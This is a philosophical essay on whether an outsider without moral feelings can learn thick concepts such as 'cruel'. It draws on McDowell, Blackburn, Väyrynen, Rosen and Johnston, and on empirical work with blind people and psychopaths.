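McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) argues against non-cognitivists, including projectivists such as Blackburn, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe the world. Some non-cognitivists explain thick concepts, such as cruel and kind, by splitting them into a neutral description and an attitude. Croom's "Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations" retells Allan Gibbard's example of the Kumi, a tribe whose word "gopa" applies to killing a member of another group in the face of danger. The Kumi recognise such a killing, call it gopa, and then glory in it. A visitor who was appalled by every such killing could still learn to use "gopa" perfectly.

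McDowell doubts that all value concepts work like "gopa". Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, complains that philosophers often invoke his argument and rarely set it out. With some help from Blomberg's version, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that every value concept can be split into a neutral description and an attitude. Then people who apply the concept are noticing a feature that is there whatever anyone values, and adding an attitude to it.
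2. In that case the feature alone settles which things the concept applies to, and the attitude plays no part in the sorting.
3. So an outsider could learn the feature from examples and go on to new cases. He would not even need to try to make sense of the attitude.
4. Two acts can't differ only in that one of them is cruel. But it doesn't follow that all cruel acts have something neutral in common. A list of them in neutral terms might go on for ever without any pattern appearing.
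5. If there is no such pattern, an outsider who relies on neutral descriptions has nothing to carry over to new cases.
6. So for some value concepts, the pattern may be invisible to anyone who lacks some grasp of the concern behind the concept.

Blackburn called the possibility described in the fourth step "shapelessness". McDowell thinks it creates a problem for non-cognitivists. They can insist that every value concept has a neutral pattern, which he finds implausible, or admit that some have none. If they admit this, he thinks they will struggle to explain why applying such a concept is making a judgement and not just "a kind of sounding off".

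McDowell's argument removes a reason for thinking that there must be a neutral pattern, but it doesn't show that there is none. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is Simon Kirchin's, that for all we know, shapelessness is true.

Väyrynen also separates two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the meaning of "cruel" contains no neutral pattern, so nobody could find one just by understanding the word. The other is that cruel acts share no neutral pattern at all. Someone might hold that all good things are pleasant, for example, without thinking that "good" means "pleasant". If all good things were pleasant, an outsider could discover this by investigation, as chemists discovered what water is made of, and then identify good things by their pleasantness. So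 only the second claim threatens the outsider's ability to sort.

### Six cases of "cruel"

Väyrynen quotes two philosophers who try to make shapelessness plausible with examples. Margaret Little's possible examples of cruelty are a kick aimed at a dog, some teasing of a sensitive person, and a party invitation that somebody forgot to send. She contrasts them with the pain of a spinal tap. Kirchin imagines someone who doesn't share her chocolate with a young child who desperately wants some. This might be cruel, but it may be kind if she is worried about the child's teeth. If somebody has just hurt the child's feelings, it may be kinder to share it after all. Six cases are enough to show the difficulty:

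- A man kicks a dog.
- A guest teases a sensitive person.
- A parent forgets to invite one child in the class to a party.
- A doctor performs a painful spinal tap.
- A woman keeps her chocolate to herself because she can't be bothered to share it.
- A woman keeps her chocolate to herself to protect the child's teeth.

Suppose Carl wants to sort such cases without asking Ruth every time. He might start with the rule that acts that cause pain are cruel, but the spinal tap is painful and not cruel. So he counts distress as a kind of pain and adds that the pain must not be for the sufferer's own good. He now gets all six right. Then he hears about a woman who turned down a proposal of marriage. His rule counts her refusal as cruel, because it distressed the man and did him no good, but she was not cruel.

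Carl therefore turns to people's states of mind, and tries the rule that an act is cruel if it causes distress that the person doing it enjoys or doesn't care about. This excludes the woman who turned down the proposal, if she was sorry to hurt the man, and still covers the original six cases, provided that the parent forgot the child because she didn't much care. It fails for a goalkeeper who saves the last penalty of a cup final and is delighted by the striker's misery, since few people would call him cruel. Carl can make an exception for games, but that would also excuse a father who plays chess with his six-year-old son and enjoys making him cry.

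The father seems cruel because he owed some concern to his son's feelings, whereas the goalkeeper didn't owe the striker any until the match was over. Carl could add "a lack of due concern" to his rule, and it would probably sort all these cases correctly. To apply it, though, he has to know how much concern is due to whom, which is a moral question. Croom finds the same problem with courage. A man in a hospital who slaps crying babies so that he can read in peace shows determination in the face of conflict, but he isn't brave. If we say that brave people show the appropriate sort of determination, our definition includes an evaluation.

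Examples like these make it likely that any short rule will either get cases wrong or contain a moral word. They can't show that no neutral rule exists, since a better rule might handle the goalkeeper and the father. Even with the imperfect rule about enjoyment and indifference, Carl would be right about the dog, the teasing and most of what people say at dinners. Some of the cases are doubtful even for Ruth. Plenty of people would call a forgotten invitation thoughtless rather than cruel, so it would be unfair to hold that one against Carl.

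### Understanding a concern without sharing it

McDowell's outsider neither shares the community's concerns nor tries to understand them. McDowell says that someone could learn to apply a concept without sharing the admiration that goes with it, but he doubts that someone could always do so without even beginning to make sense of that admiration.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), describes an observer who tries to understand a community's concepts. In the passages Blomberg quotes, this observer can understand the concepts, and anticipate how the community's members will use them, without holding their values. But the observer has to "grasp imaginatively" the evaluative point of a concept. A historian of duelling, for instance, may be able to tell which remarks a gentleman would have treated as an insult to his honour, and which he would have laughed off,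 although she thinks the practice was idiotic. She imagines caring about her standing among her equals as gentlemen did, and asks what would then seem intolerable.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives an example of how this understanding can be missing. An elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. Tsu says that a Chinese person would see an act of filial piety, while someone from elsewhere might watch the performance several times, notice what the performances had in common, and still have no idea why they were pious. But if somebody explained that the man wanted his parents to feel that their child was still young, and so that they were not so old, the visitor could probably guess some other things a devoted son might do.

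R. M. Hare, who defended the splitting of thick concepts, thought that an outsider needed no such insight. He imagined a hard-bitten person who recognises the qualities that other people call kind but doesn't value them himself. Hare thought it would be easy to predict that the others will also call a new person kind if her qualities are slightly different. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes what he needs to prove, namely that the qualities form a neutral pattern that can be extended to new examples. Blomberg also points out that McDowell never required the outsider to accept the community's values.

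However, Blomberg thinks that Hare's misreading is partly the fault of his opponents, who have not explained how grasping the point of a concept differs from accepting the evaluation in it. Someone who understands chess can see that a move is strong because it traps the queen, even if he doesn't care who wins. He can take up the aim of winning to judge the move and drop it afterwards. Similarly, Carl might ask what he would object to in the joke if he cared about the colleague's feelings. He would be using Ruth's concern to sort cases without having it.

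Not everyone could do this equally well. In another note, McDowell allows that a person can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it is close enough to one of his own. Carl has a good start, since he has presumably been laughed at himself and disliked it. An outsider who had never minded anything would have nothing comparable to draw on. So the argument applies most strongly to an outsider who has no concerns like ours, or who never tries to use them, and it does not exclude everyone who lacks the moral response.

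### Blackburn's reply

Blackburn accepts that some concepts have no neutral pattern, but denies that this is a problem for him. Funny things may have nothing in common except that they amuse us. To explain this, we only need to suppose that people react in the same way to many different things, not that they perceive a further property, funniness, that unites them. Blomberg reports him as holding that we have no reason to expect a unifying feature in advance.

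Blackburn still needs to explain how people can be consistent about such concepts, since McDowell had suggested that they would only be sounding off. He replies that consistency in ethics requires us to be troubled if we react differently to two cases and can't find any difference between them. It does not require that all the things we condemn belong to one kind. If Ruth condemns the impression of the stammer but laughs at an impression of somebody's lisp, she ought to look for a difference, and to think again if she can't find one. She can do this without a formula that covers every cruel joke.

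This seems a good defence of projectivism, but Carl has the same difficulty predicting what Ruth will condemn whether she is perceiving a property or reacting to a mixed collection of things. Blackburn's account is more encouraging for him in one respect, because reactions have causes that he can study. He may find a pattern in the people who react, even if the acts they react to have no pattern in common.

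Blackburn also doubts that the most important moral concepts are shapeless, as he thinks funny, gross and divine are. He thinks cruel and courageous have a neutral shape, because people use such words to guide one another's conduct and need to know roughly what sort of thing they are recommending or forbidding. A concept with a shape is also easier to teach. These are reasons to expect the word "cruel" to have a limited range, and it does, since nobody calls a sunset cruel outside poetry. But knowing that range does not give someone a rule for applying the word within it. Carl knew the range from the beginning but had trouble with cases inside it, such as the goalkeeper and the father.

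### Learning from finitely many cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith are less willing to give up the idea that there is a pattern. The abstract of their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) starts from the claim that descriptive information does much to determine moral judgements. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our original judgement.

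Tsu sets out, and rejects, an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People meet only a limited number of examples of any concept, yet they can then apply it to new cases and largely agree. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common that learners have picked up on. This common feature may be enormously complex and impossible to put into words, but they think it must exist. Without it, the acts people call wrong would have no pattern, and it would be incredible that people managed to use the word so consistently.

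They apply this even to Wittgenstein's example of a concept whose instances have no common feature, the concept of a game. Suppose that one game shares a feature with a second, the second shares a different feature with a third, and so on, so that no feature runs through them all. The games still have something in common, which is that each has at least one feature on the list of these shared features. This would be trivial if it meant only that each game was one of the games. Tsu agrees that it means more, because a newly invented game could have one of the listed features, but he complains that nobody has produced the list.

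Jonathan Dancy answers the argument by denying that people learn concepts by picking out something that all the examples share. He relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose experiments, as Tsu describes them, suggest that people learn the features of typical examples. Her subjects recognised a robin as a bird faster than they recognised a penguin as one, which is hard to explain if they were checking both for the same common feature. A person who learned "cruel" in this way would compare new acts with a few typical ones, such as kicking a dog, and cruel acts need not all have a property in common.

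Dancy's reply blocks the inference from people's ability to learn moral concepts to a feature common to all the cases, but it makes it easier for an outsider to apply those concepts. If people sort cases by their resemblance to typical ones, an outsider who knew the typical cases could do the same. He would only need to know which resemblances count, though that is a lot to know. In many neutral respects, forgetting to invite a child to a party is more like forgetting to buy milk than like kicking a dog, and one has to think about the child to see it the other way. Tsu makes a general version of this point when he objects that Jackson, Pettit and Smith talk about similarity without specifying a measure of it. Croom quotes Dancy's own view that a person from another culture who missed the point of a thick concept could not predict its use "on the basis of descriptive similarities alone".

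Children have to learn which resemblances count for cruelty too. They learn partly by being corrected, and an outsider can also be corrected. Pettit observes in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* that conditioning can make even a simple animal sensitive to instances of a class, although he thinks people need joint action and teaching to become aware of the class as such. If Carl made a thousand guesses about jokes and Ruth told him each time whether he was right, he would very likely improve, and he might learn to attend to the person left out before he could say why it helped.

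The argument from finite learning therefore shows that the verdicts must follow a pattern at some level, because finite brains produce them after a finite education, but it doesn't prove its intended conclusion, that cruel acts have a common neutral feature. At the very least, the acts that people call cruel are those that would have a certain effect on people brought up in a certain way. This is a neutral pattern of a sort, although nobody could use it as a rule without an accurate model of those people.

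### Horses, pain and old trees

Väyrynen objects that shapelessness has little to do with value. Philosophers have found it very hard to say what all horses have in common without using the word "horse" or relying on the concept, and the same is true of "red". "Painful" seems to be another example, as it may apply to creatures whose bodies work quite differently. In biology, the name of a bodily structure can still apply when the genes and cells that normally produce the structure change. Very many words cover a set of things that nobody can describe without using the word itself. If "cruel" is one of them, that may be no more mysterious than it is for "horse".

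The lack of a definition in other terms doesn't by itself prevent outsiders from recognizing a class of things. A person doesn't have to love horses, or see the point of loving them, to tell them from donkeys. She learns the difference by looking at many horses. An argument that outsiders can't recognize cruel acts therefore has to add something about cruelty in particular, such as that only someone who minds about suffering can see the relevant similarities.

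McDowell could reply that he never meant shapelessness to be special to value, since he thinks that even the number series depends on a shared sense of similarity. Väyrynen considers a reply of this kind and answers that most philosophers who draw large conclusions from shapelessness would not want to extend it so widely. The reply also makes the outsider's position less unusual. If the outsider can learn the concepts of number and horse despite this dependence, McDowell needs another reason to think he would fail with cruelty. The best available reason comes from McDowell's note about hard cases, which says that people only partly share the sense of similarity that ethics requires, but this is a difficulty for insiders too.

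Väyrynen also thinks that some apparent shapelessness is due to context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee don't have an age in common, because what counts as old depends on what we are talking about. Once a context has fixed the standard, old things are simply those above a certain age. He suggests that "selfish" may work in the same way. If a context fixes how much more happiness for others a person may pass up for the sake of her own before she counts as selfish, then anyone who can measure happiness can apply the word. An outsider would still have to find out the standard, which people argue about, but when they agree he can learn it from the way they talk.

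### Rules and learners

Probably nobody can write a usable rule for "cruel" in neutral terms. Carl's attempts failed as McDowell would have predicted, and nobody seems to have done better. The stronger claim, that cruel acts have no neutral pattern of any kind, remains unproved. It doesn't follow from the lack of a usable rule that no outsider could learn to tell which acts are cruel, and the arguments for that claim are much weaker. People learn many concepts that they can't define, and they do it from examples and correction, which are available to outsiders too.

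The argument still has some force against an outsider who knows only neutral facts about a few examples and has no idea why anyone cares. He might well misapply the concept, because the examples are similar in many ways and only some of those similarities count. But he can improve his chances with more examples, or by trying to imagine the concern behind the concept. Researchers who train machines on human moral judgements are in effect testing how well a learner can do from examples alone.

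An outsider who learns a moral concept from insiders' verdicts also learns their mistakes. Väyrynen points out that the argument about outsiders tacitly assumes that insiders apply their concept correctly. An outsider trained in a slave-owning society might learn to predict its use of "cruel" perfectly, and would then say that flogging a slave was not cruel. To do better, he would also have to learn how people criticise and revise their verdicts. That is harder, because there are fewer examples to learn from and people arguing about a hard case often disagree about who won. Insiders are not much better placed, though, since most people brought up in that society made the same mistake.

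An outsider's success so far could never guarantee that he would go on as we do. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, he might agree with Ruth about every joke for years and then give an astonishing verdict on the next one. The same is true of any two human beings, but Ruth trusts her friends both because of their record and because they were once children like her, with similar bodies and similar fears. She can extend most of that trust to Carl. With an outsider of another kind, she would have little except the record and would have reason to be careful about cases unlike any in it.

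## What can be known without having the response

Suppose Ruth has spent a year correcting Carl's guesses about which jokes are cruel, and he can now tell whether a new joke is cruel about as reliably as she can. He still feels nothing about any of the jokes. He seems to know which ones are cruel, yet he also seems to be missing something. A colour-blind man shopping for red tomatoes is in a similar position, and it is easier to say what he knows.

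### Finding out colours without seeing them

The man can ask the stallholder which tomatoes are red. He can learn to predict from the tomatoes' softness and smell which ones other shoppers will call red. Or he can use a spectrometer, which measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength.

With the spectrometer he no longer needs the stallholder's eyes, but he still relies on other people's colour vision. The spectrometer gives him only numbers, and to turn them into a colour he needs to know which spectra look alike to people with normal vision. Surfaces with quite different spectra can look the same shade because the eye has only three kinds of cone cell. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination drew up a standard that scientists still use, based on experiments in which seventeen people matched coloured lights.

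He can also check that people with normal vision are detecting something. He can mark the backs of two cards that look identical to him, shuffle them and ask a friend which is red. If she picks the same card after each of twenty shuffles, he has excellent evidence that the cards differ in a way that she can see and he can't.

Carl can run a version of this test by describing twenty new jokes separately to Ruth and a friend of hers and seeing whether they agree. If they do, the jokes must differ in some way that both women respond to. But the women may only share a prejudice, as two snobs might agree about which accents are vulgar. The man with the cards can use a spectrometer to find the difference for himself. Carl has no equivalent instrument if cruel acts share no neutral pattern. He could measure the colleague's pulse, but distress is a poor guide to cruelty. He could adjust a more complicated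 meter only by comparing its readings with the verdicts of people he had already decided to trust.

### Rosen's anthropologist

Gideon Rosen's anthropologist also relies on insiders, but she studies them instead of trusting them. His 1994 paper, *Objectivity and Modern Idealism*, is about whether some facts are less objective than others because they depend on minds. Brynjarsdóttir, who sets out his arguments to answer them, reports an example about fox terriers. Being annoying to fox terriers means causing a certain mental response in them, but anybody can list things that annoy them, such as pulling their tails and poking them in the eye. Rosen thinks that facts about what annoys fox terriers are as objective as facts about what is poisonous, and that it makes no difference if the responses are our own.

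Rosen then supposes that a thing is funny if and only if we would judge it funny when fully informed about its other features. An anthropologist who didn't share our sense of humour could live among us for years, record our judgements, and learn to predict fairly reliably what we would say about a new joke. To her, facts about what we would find funny would be ordinary facts about how some people behave. Rosen thinks they are the same facts for us, because metaphysically "biography and autobiography are on a par".

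Brynjarsdóttir replies that Rosen has left out disagreement. It may be an objective fact that boy-band music annoys 57 per cent of humans, but people who accept the figure can still disagree about whether the music is annoying. If Emma finds Grover funny and Harriet doesn't, one option is that he is merely funny to Emma and not to Harriet. His funniness would then depend on minds in a way that his height doesn't.

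The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Subjectivism and the anthropological perspective* gives another reply, that something can depend on one mind and still be discovered by another. Whenever one person invents something, another can discover that they did, as a historian might discover whether the pavlova came from Australia or New Zealand. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley believed that tables are only ideas in minds. If he were right, an angel could discover that Fred was perceiving a table, but the table would still depend on a mind.

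These replies may well defeat Rosen's conclusion about objectivity, but they don't show that the anthropologist learns nothing. The angel discovers what Fred is perceiving, and a patient observer could learn that Grover is funny to Emma. So a fact can depend on responses without being hidden from everyone who lacks them. Brynjarsdóttir also mentions Tim Crane's different definition of a subjective fact, as one that a person can learn only by having a certain kind of experience or occupying a certain position in the world. If the joke's cruelty is a fact of this kind, Carl can't learn it by any amount of fieldwork.

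### Whether the laughter was deserved

Rosen's anthropologist succeeds partly because Rosen assumes that the group's judgements determine what is funny. If a joke is funny only when it merits amusement, as McDowell thinks, her record of who laughed isn't enough to show whether the joke is funny.

An observer with no sense of humour can record more than when people laugh. People also criticise one another's amusement, and sometimes apologise for their own. By recording this too, she could learn to predict which responses the group would stand by after an argument, and so know what is funny by the group's own standards. If meriting amusement is nothing more than surviving that kind of criticism, she can know which jokes merit it. But if the group's criticism can itself be bad, as McDowell would insist, she still doesn't know which jokes merit amusement.

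The difficulty also affects attempts to train moral feeling. John Allman and Jim Woodward suggest that people can learn to make quick moral judgements the way a new nurse learns to judge what is wrong with a baby. The nurse chooses a treatment and sees whether the symptoms go away. After enough cases she can tell at a glance what to do, though she may not be able to explain how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear what in ethics could correspond to the baby's recovery. Empathy may teach someone that other people suffer from what he did, or disapprove of it, but he would also need to learn that their disapproval was deserved. Ruth had no such feedback either, so outsiders are not the only ones who lack it.

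In another example, Rosen supposes that a law is constitutional if and only if a majority of the United States Supreme Court would judge it so after informed and unbiased deliberation. A journalist could become very good at forecasting these judgments. A judge on the court can't rely on forecasts in the same way, because predicting her own vote doesn't help her decide how to vote, and she has to look at the law. Similarly, Ruth can't decide whether a joke is cruel by predicting what she will think of it. The anthropologist avoids this problem as long as she only has to report other people's verdicts.

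A survey of what people feel can't settle whether a feeling is merited, just as a poll of mathematicians can't make a proof valid. But someone who finds mathematics tedious can still check the proof, and someone who has never been afraid can work out that an adder merits fear. So an outsider can know some facts about which feelings are merited. Facts about cruelty or funniness would be hidden from him only if judging whether indignation or amusement is merited required the capacity to feel it, and that needs a separate argument.

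### Johnston on being moved

Johnston (2001) argues in *The Authority of Affect* that we need the right feelings to see the specific ways in which a person or a situation is appealing or repellent. "Affect" is his word for the feelings in which things strike us as having these qualities. As the chair of a philosophy department, he read a great deal of praise and noticed that even sincere praise sounds hollow if any admirer might have said it. People who are really taken with someone notice details, including what look like small flaws.

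Johnston is mostly interested in very specific values, such as the particular way in which one face is beautiful, rather than beauty in general. He compares them to cherry red, which people need to have seen to make many judgements about it. On his view, anyone who has never been moved by such values is ignorant of them. He allows that a person need not be moved every time, because a cool response is sometimes appropriate. Ruth wouldn't lose her knowledge of cruelty just because she was too tired one evening to be indignant.

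The observation about praise shows that feeling and detailed knowledge usually go together, but not that the knowledge requires the feeling. A speechwriter who never met the dead man could interview his widow and write a eulogy full of exact and loving details. Those details would come from someone who loved him, as Johnston would expect, but the speechwriter would know them too.

Johnston's main argument is about what he calls the authority of affect. When we feel the appeal of something, we are more likely to pursue it, and it also makes sense to us that we do. He adapts an example from Warren Quinn in which a man has a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, although he has no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. The man may act on the urge, but he will wonder why he is doing it. Judging that an activity is worthwhile doesn't fully remove this kind of puzzlement. Johnston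 imagines a lecturer who is teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time and begins to hear his own words as a stranger might overhear them at a bus station. He still thinks the course is valuable, and his students are enjoying it, but he has to force himself to finish.

Johnston thinks the best explanation is that feeling reveals values to us. Projectivists have to treat the urge to turn doorknobs and our revulsion at injuring somebody as psychological forces of the same general sort. He thinks they can't explain why only the revulsion seems to give us a reason to keep it if it begins to fade. A projectivist could reply that the revulsion fits with many of our other concerns, including our affection for particular people, while the urge fits with nothing. Johnston partly answers this by saying that the urge would still be baffling if it came with a wish to preserve it. But one wish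 isn't much like a whole set of concerns, so the reply still seems good.

Even if Johnston is right about projectivism, he may not have shown that Carl is ignorant. He compares desire without feeling to the clairvoyance of a man who suddenly has detailed convictions about what is happening in the next room, though he sees and hears nothing there. The convictions would bewilder him at first, and might be justified only later, once he had found them reliable. But Carl has a year's record of getting jokes right. If a good record can justify the clairvoyant's convictions, it can justify Carl's, and he may know that a joke was cruel. But he lacks Ruth's feeling, which makes sense of minding the cruelty.

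Johnston also disagrees with sensibility theorists about what values are. He thinks that beings without a suitable sensibility have no access to them, but that the values exist anyway. Vultures, he says, may detect something that people can't. He also argues that the dispositional account is incoherent, because if a scene's beauty were its tendency to present that very beauty to us, the property would have to contain itself. So even if some values are hidden from beings without certain feelings, that is not evidence for McDowell's or Wiggins's theory in particular.

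### Mary and the person who feels no awe

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that physical science leaves out some facts, though he later rejected the argument.

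Before she left the room, Mary could have sorted tomatoes perfectly with instruments, and she understood the causes of colour better than anyone. Philosophers explain what changed in several ways. David Lewis thought she gained abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it by sight, but no new information. Others think she came to know an old fact in a new way. Even if she learned a new fact, it was probably about human experience, since she already knew that the tomatoes were red. By the same reasoning, if Carl felt indignant for the first time, he would learn what indignation is like, but he might not learn anything new about the joke.

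According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Pelser makes a similar comparison with colour-blindness. A colour-blind person may know on good authority that something is red without being acquainted with its redness. Likewise, someone incapable of awe may learn from others that a mountain is sublime but have no direct access to its sublimity. Pelser thinks that to experience something as funny just is to be amused by it. In his dissertation, *Emotion, evaluative perception, and epistemic goods*, he claims that emotional experience is necessary for the "best and deepest" human understanding of value. This is a weaker claim than that people who lack the experience know nothing about value.

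Deonna and Teroni (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, describe a view on which the loss would go further. A person blind from birth may have an indirect grasp of colour concepts, but she doesn't understand them as sighted people do. On this view, someone who had never been amused would have the same trouble with the word "funny", because to judge a joke funny is to judge that amusement is appropriate to it, and anyone who doesn't know what amusement is has an incomplete grasp of that judgement. If that is right, it is harder to separate what Carl would learn about indignation from what he would learn about the joke.

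The paper quotes Peter Goldie, who became afraid of ice after he fell on it and says that he then thought of its danger in a new way. But he already knew before the fall that ice was dangerous, and he could have warned other people about it. The example would be more useful for showing what can be known without fear if he had never been afraid of anything.

Deonna and Teroni also describe a rival account, on which emotions help us understand values because they organise our attention and prepare us to act. To be offensive is then to merit the kind of attention that an angry person pays to an insult. An outsider could learn a lot about this attention, because people can describe how anger makes them keep going over a remark and what it makes them want to do to the person who made it. So how much he fails to understand depends on whether an emotion is more like a sensation or more like a way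 of attending and acting.

In some respects Carl is better off than the colour-blind man. *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value* compares seeing moral value with seeing emotion in someone's face. Nobody can see a white table as black by trying, but if a friend urges us to see a tearful face as happy, we may succeed. We can also keep getting better at seeing emotion in faces for most of our lives. If moral perception is like that, Carl may be able to learn to see some of what Ruth sees.

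Carl can also ask for reasons. Johnston thinks our feelings can make an action seem so apt that nobody needs to justify it. Michael Brady, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks emotions do raise a demand for justification. If you say you can see a dog outside, people don't usually ask why, but they might well ask why you are afraid of it. When Carl asks Ruth why the joke was cruel, she mentions the stammer and the fact that the colleague was sitting across the table, rather than her own indignation. A colour-blind man would learn much less by asking his friend why a tomato was red.

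### Taking moral beliefs on trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples based on Laura Frances Callahan's work. Nina asks a specialist whether she can deduct the expenses of her charitable work from her taxes, and believes the answer. Aleksi asks a wise friend whether it is generally wrong to mislead people by leaving out unfavourable details, and believes the answer. Both advisers are right, and Nina and Aleksi have good reason to trust them. Yet many philosophers think there is something wrong with what Aleksi did. They don't object if someone changes her mind about eating fish because a biologist has told her that fish feel pain. The problem seems to be relying on someone else for the purely moral part of a belief.

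Guy Fletcher's explanation of this is that it is hard to form moral feelings on another person's word, as it is hard to admire a painting just because someone says it is admirable. Callahan objects that we would be even more alarmed if Aleksi did become passionate about misleading omissions only because his friend had told him they were wrong.

Alison Hills thinks that testimony can give people moral knowledge but does not easily give them moral understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, she thinks, people must grasp which features make it wrong, be able to explain this, and know what would have to be different for the act to be right. Carl could do this if Ruth gave him her reasons as well as her verdict, and he practised applying them to new cases. He might then say that the impression would have been harmless if the colleague had asked for it, and that mocking a minister for being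 pompous is different. He would understand cruelty in Hills's sense even if it didn't bother him.

Callahan argues that understanding also requires feeling and motivation. Someone who understands that a practice is wrong because it is racist must be disposed to feel angry or sad about it for that reason, and be willing to avoid it or intervene. By this standard Carl doesn't understand cruelty, however well he can explain it. Callahan points out that a person could have all the abilities Hills describes and still do the right thing for the wrong reasons, and so deserve no credit for it. But perhaps this shows only that credit requires more than understanding. We don't usually say that a doctor who smokes has failed to understand why smoking is dangerous, but we do tell a bully who can recite the school rules that he doesn't understand what he did.

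Feeling also prompts people to look for an explanation. Deonna and Teroni describe a man at breakfast who begins to feel ashamed of something about the previous night. As he tries to remember what he said, he gradually realises that he made a fool of himself. Brady thinks that prompting this kind of search is the main way emotions contribute to our understanding of value. Carl may explain a cruel joke very well when Ruth asks him to, but he has nothing like shame or indignation to make him wonder about it when she isn't there.

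### What blind people know about colour

Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University has studied adults who have been blind since birth, and so can't have some of the experiences that philosophers discuss in these examples. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, compared 20 blind adults with two groups of sighted people. The participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour.

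This is surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If the blind participants had mostly been memorising descriptions, they should have done best on colour. The researchers concluded that the participants inferred much of the rest. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur.

*Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*, published by Bedny's group in 2021, tested Locke's suggestion that people who had never seen might learn that marigolds are yellow but would not understand colour. The results were nearly the opposite. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were. Both groups also made similar judgements about objects the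 researchers had invented, and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

These studies suggest that a person without colour experience will make mistakes in sorting but can still understand a good deal about why things are sorted as they are. They don't show that she understands what redness is like, which is what Deonna and Teroni's comparison denies, because these tasks couldn't measure that.

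*Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* compares how 64 men with red-green colour blindness and 66 other men matched 12 colours with 20 emotions. Some participants read the names of the colours and others saw patches. The colour-blind men and the other men gave similar answers, with a correlation of 0.82 for the names and 0.80 for the patches, and the severity of a man's colour blindness made no difference. So men who have never seen red as others do can know what feelings people associate with it. But these men do see some colours, and they learned the associations from the same culture as everyone else.

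### What psychopaths know about wrongness

Of the conditions researchers have studied, psychopathy is the closest to Carl's. Psychologists usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist, which an interviewer scores from a conversation and the person's records. Some items concern feeling, such as callousness and lack of remorse, and others concern impulsive and criminal behaviour. A person with a high score has weak feelings of certain kinds but does not necessarily lack all feeling.

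In an influential 1995 experiment, James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in high-security hospitals in England. He told them short stories in which children either did things like hitting another child or broke school rules, for instance by talking in class. He then asked whether the behaviour would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would not. The non-psychopathic patients drew this distinction, but the psychopaths said that both kinds of behaviour would still be wrong. Blair had expected them to make the opposite mistake and say that hitting would be all right without a rule. He suggested that they may have wanted to seem reformed in the hope of getting out. The psychopaths were also less likely than the other patients to mention the harm to the victim when they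 explained why something was wrong.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, studied 109 prisoners with a range of psychopathy scores. So that prisoners couldn't make a good impression by condemning everything, the researchers told them that other people had judged half of the acts on a list to be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out those acts. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

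Their method makes strategic answers less likely, but it also lets a prisoner succeed by working out what other people condemn, as Rosen's anthropologist does. So the result is evidence that psychopaths can sort acts in line with other people's verdicts, but it gives little evidence about whether they make moral judgements of their own.

Later work also does not support the simple view that psychopaths are morally blind. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined the results of about two dozen studies and found that people with higher psychopathy scores differed only slightly from others in their moral judgements and were only slightly worse at moral reasoning. The correlations were between about 0.1 and 0.2. In 2020 Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths reviewed research on people who score highly on Hare's checklist and found little support for the popular view that they have no conscience.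 Where psychopaths do judge badly, Heidi Maibom and Joshua May, both cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that problems in reasoning are a better explanation than lack of feeling.

The evidence about understanding is weaker. Blair's finding about explanations suggests that psychopaths may know which acts are wrong without grasping why it matters that somebody gets hurt, but his groups were very small. The stories were also easy, since nobody needs much sensibility to see that hitting a child is worse than talking in class. It would be more informative to ask about cases like the goalkeeper who enjoys the striker's misery and the father who enjoys beating his small son at chess.

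Psychopaths seem to differ most clearly from other people in motivation. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopaths judged a set of moral dilemmas much as other offenders and people with no criminal record did. They summed up their conclusion in their title, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong But Don't Care*. Hume would have expected this, since he thought a person could know virtue without conforming to it. McDowell would probably reply that these people can repeat the verdicts of others but don't see what a kind person sees. The experiments can't settle the disagreement, because both philosophers can accept all the participants' answers. It would help to know how psychopaths handle new and difficult cases when they have no verdicts to imitate, and what features of a case they notice without prompting.

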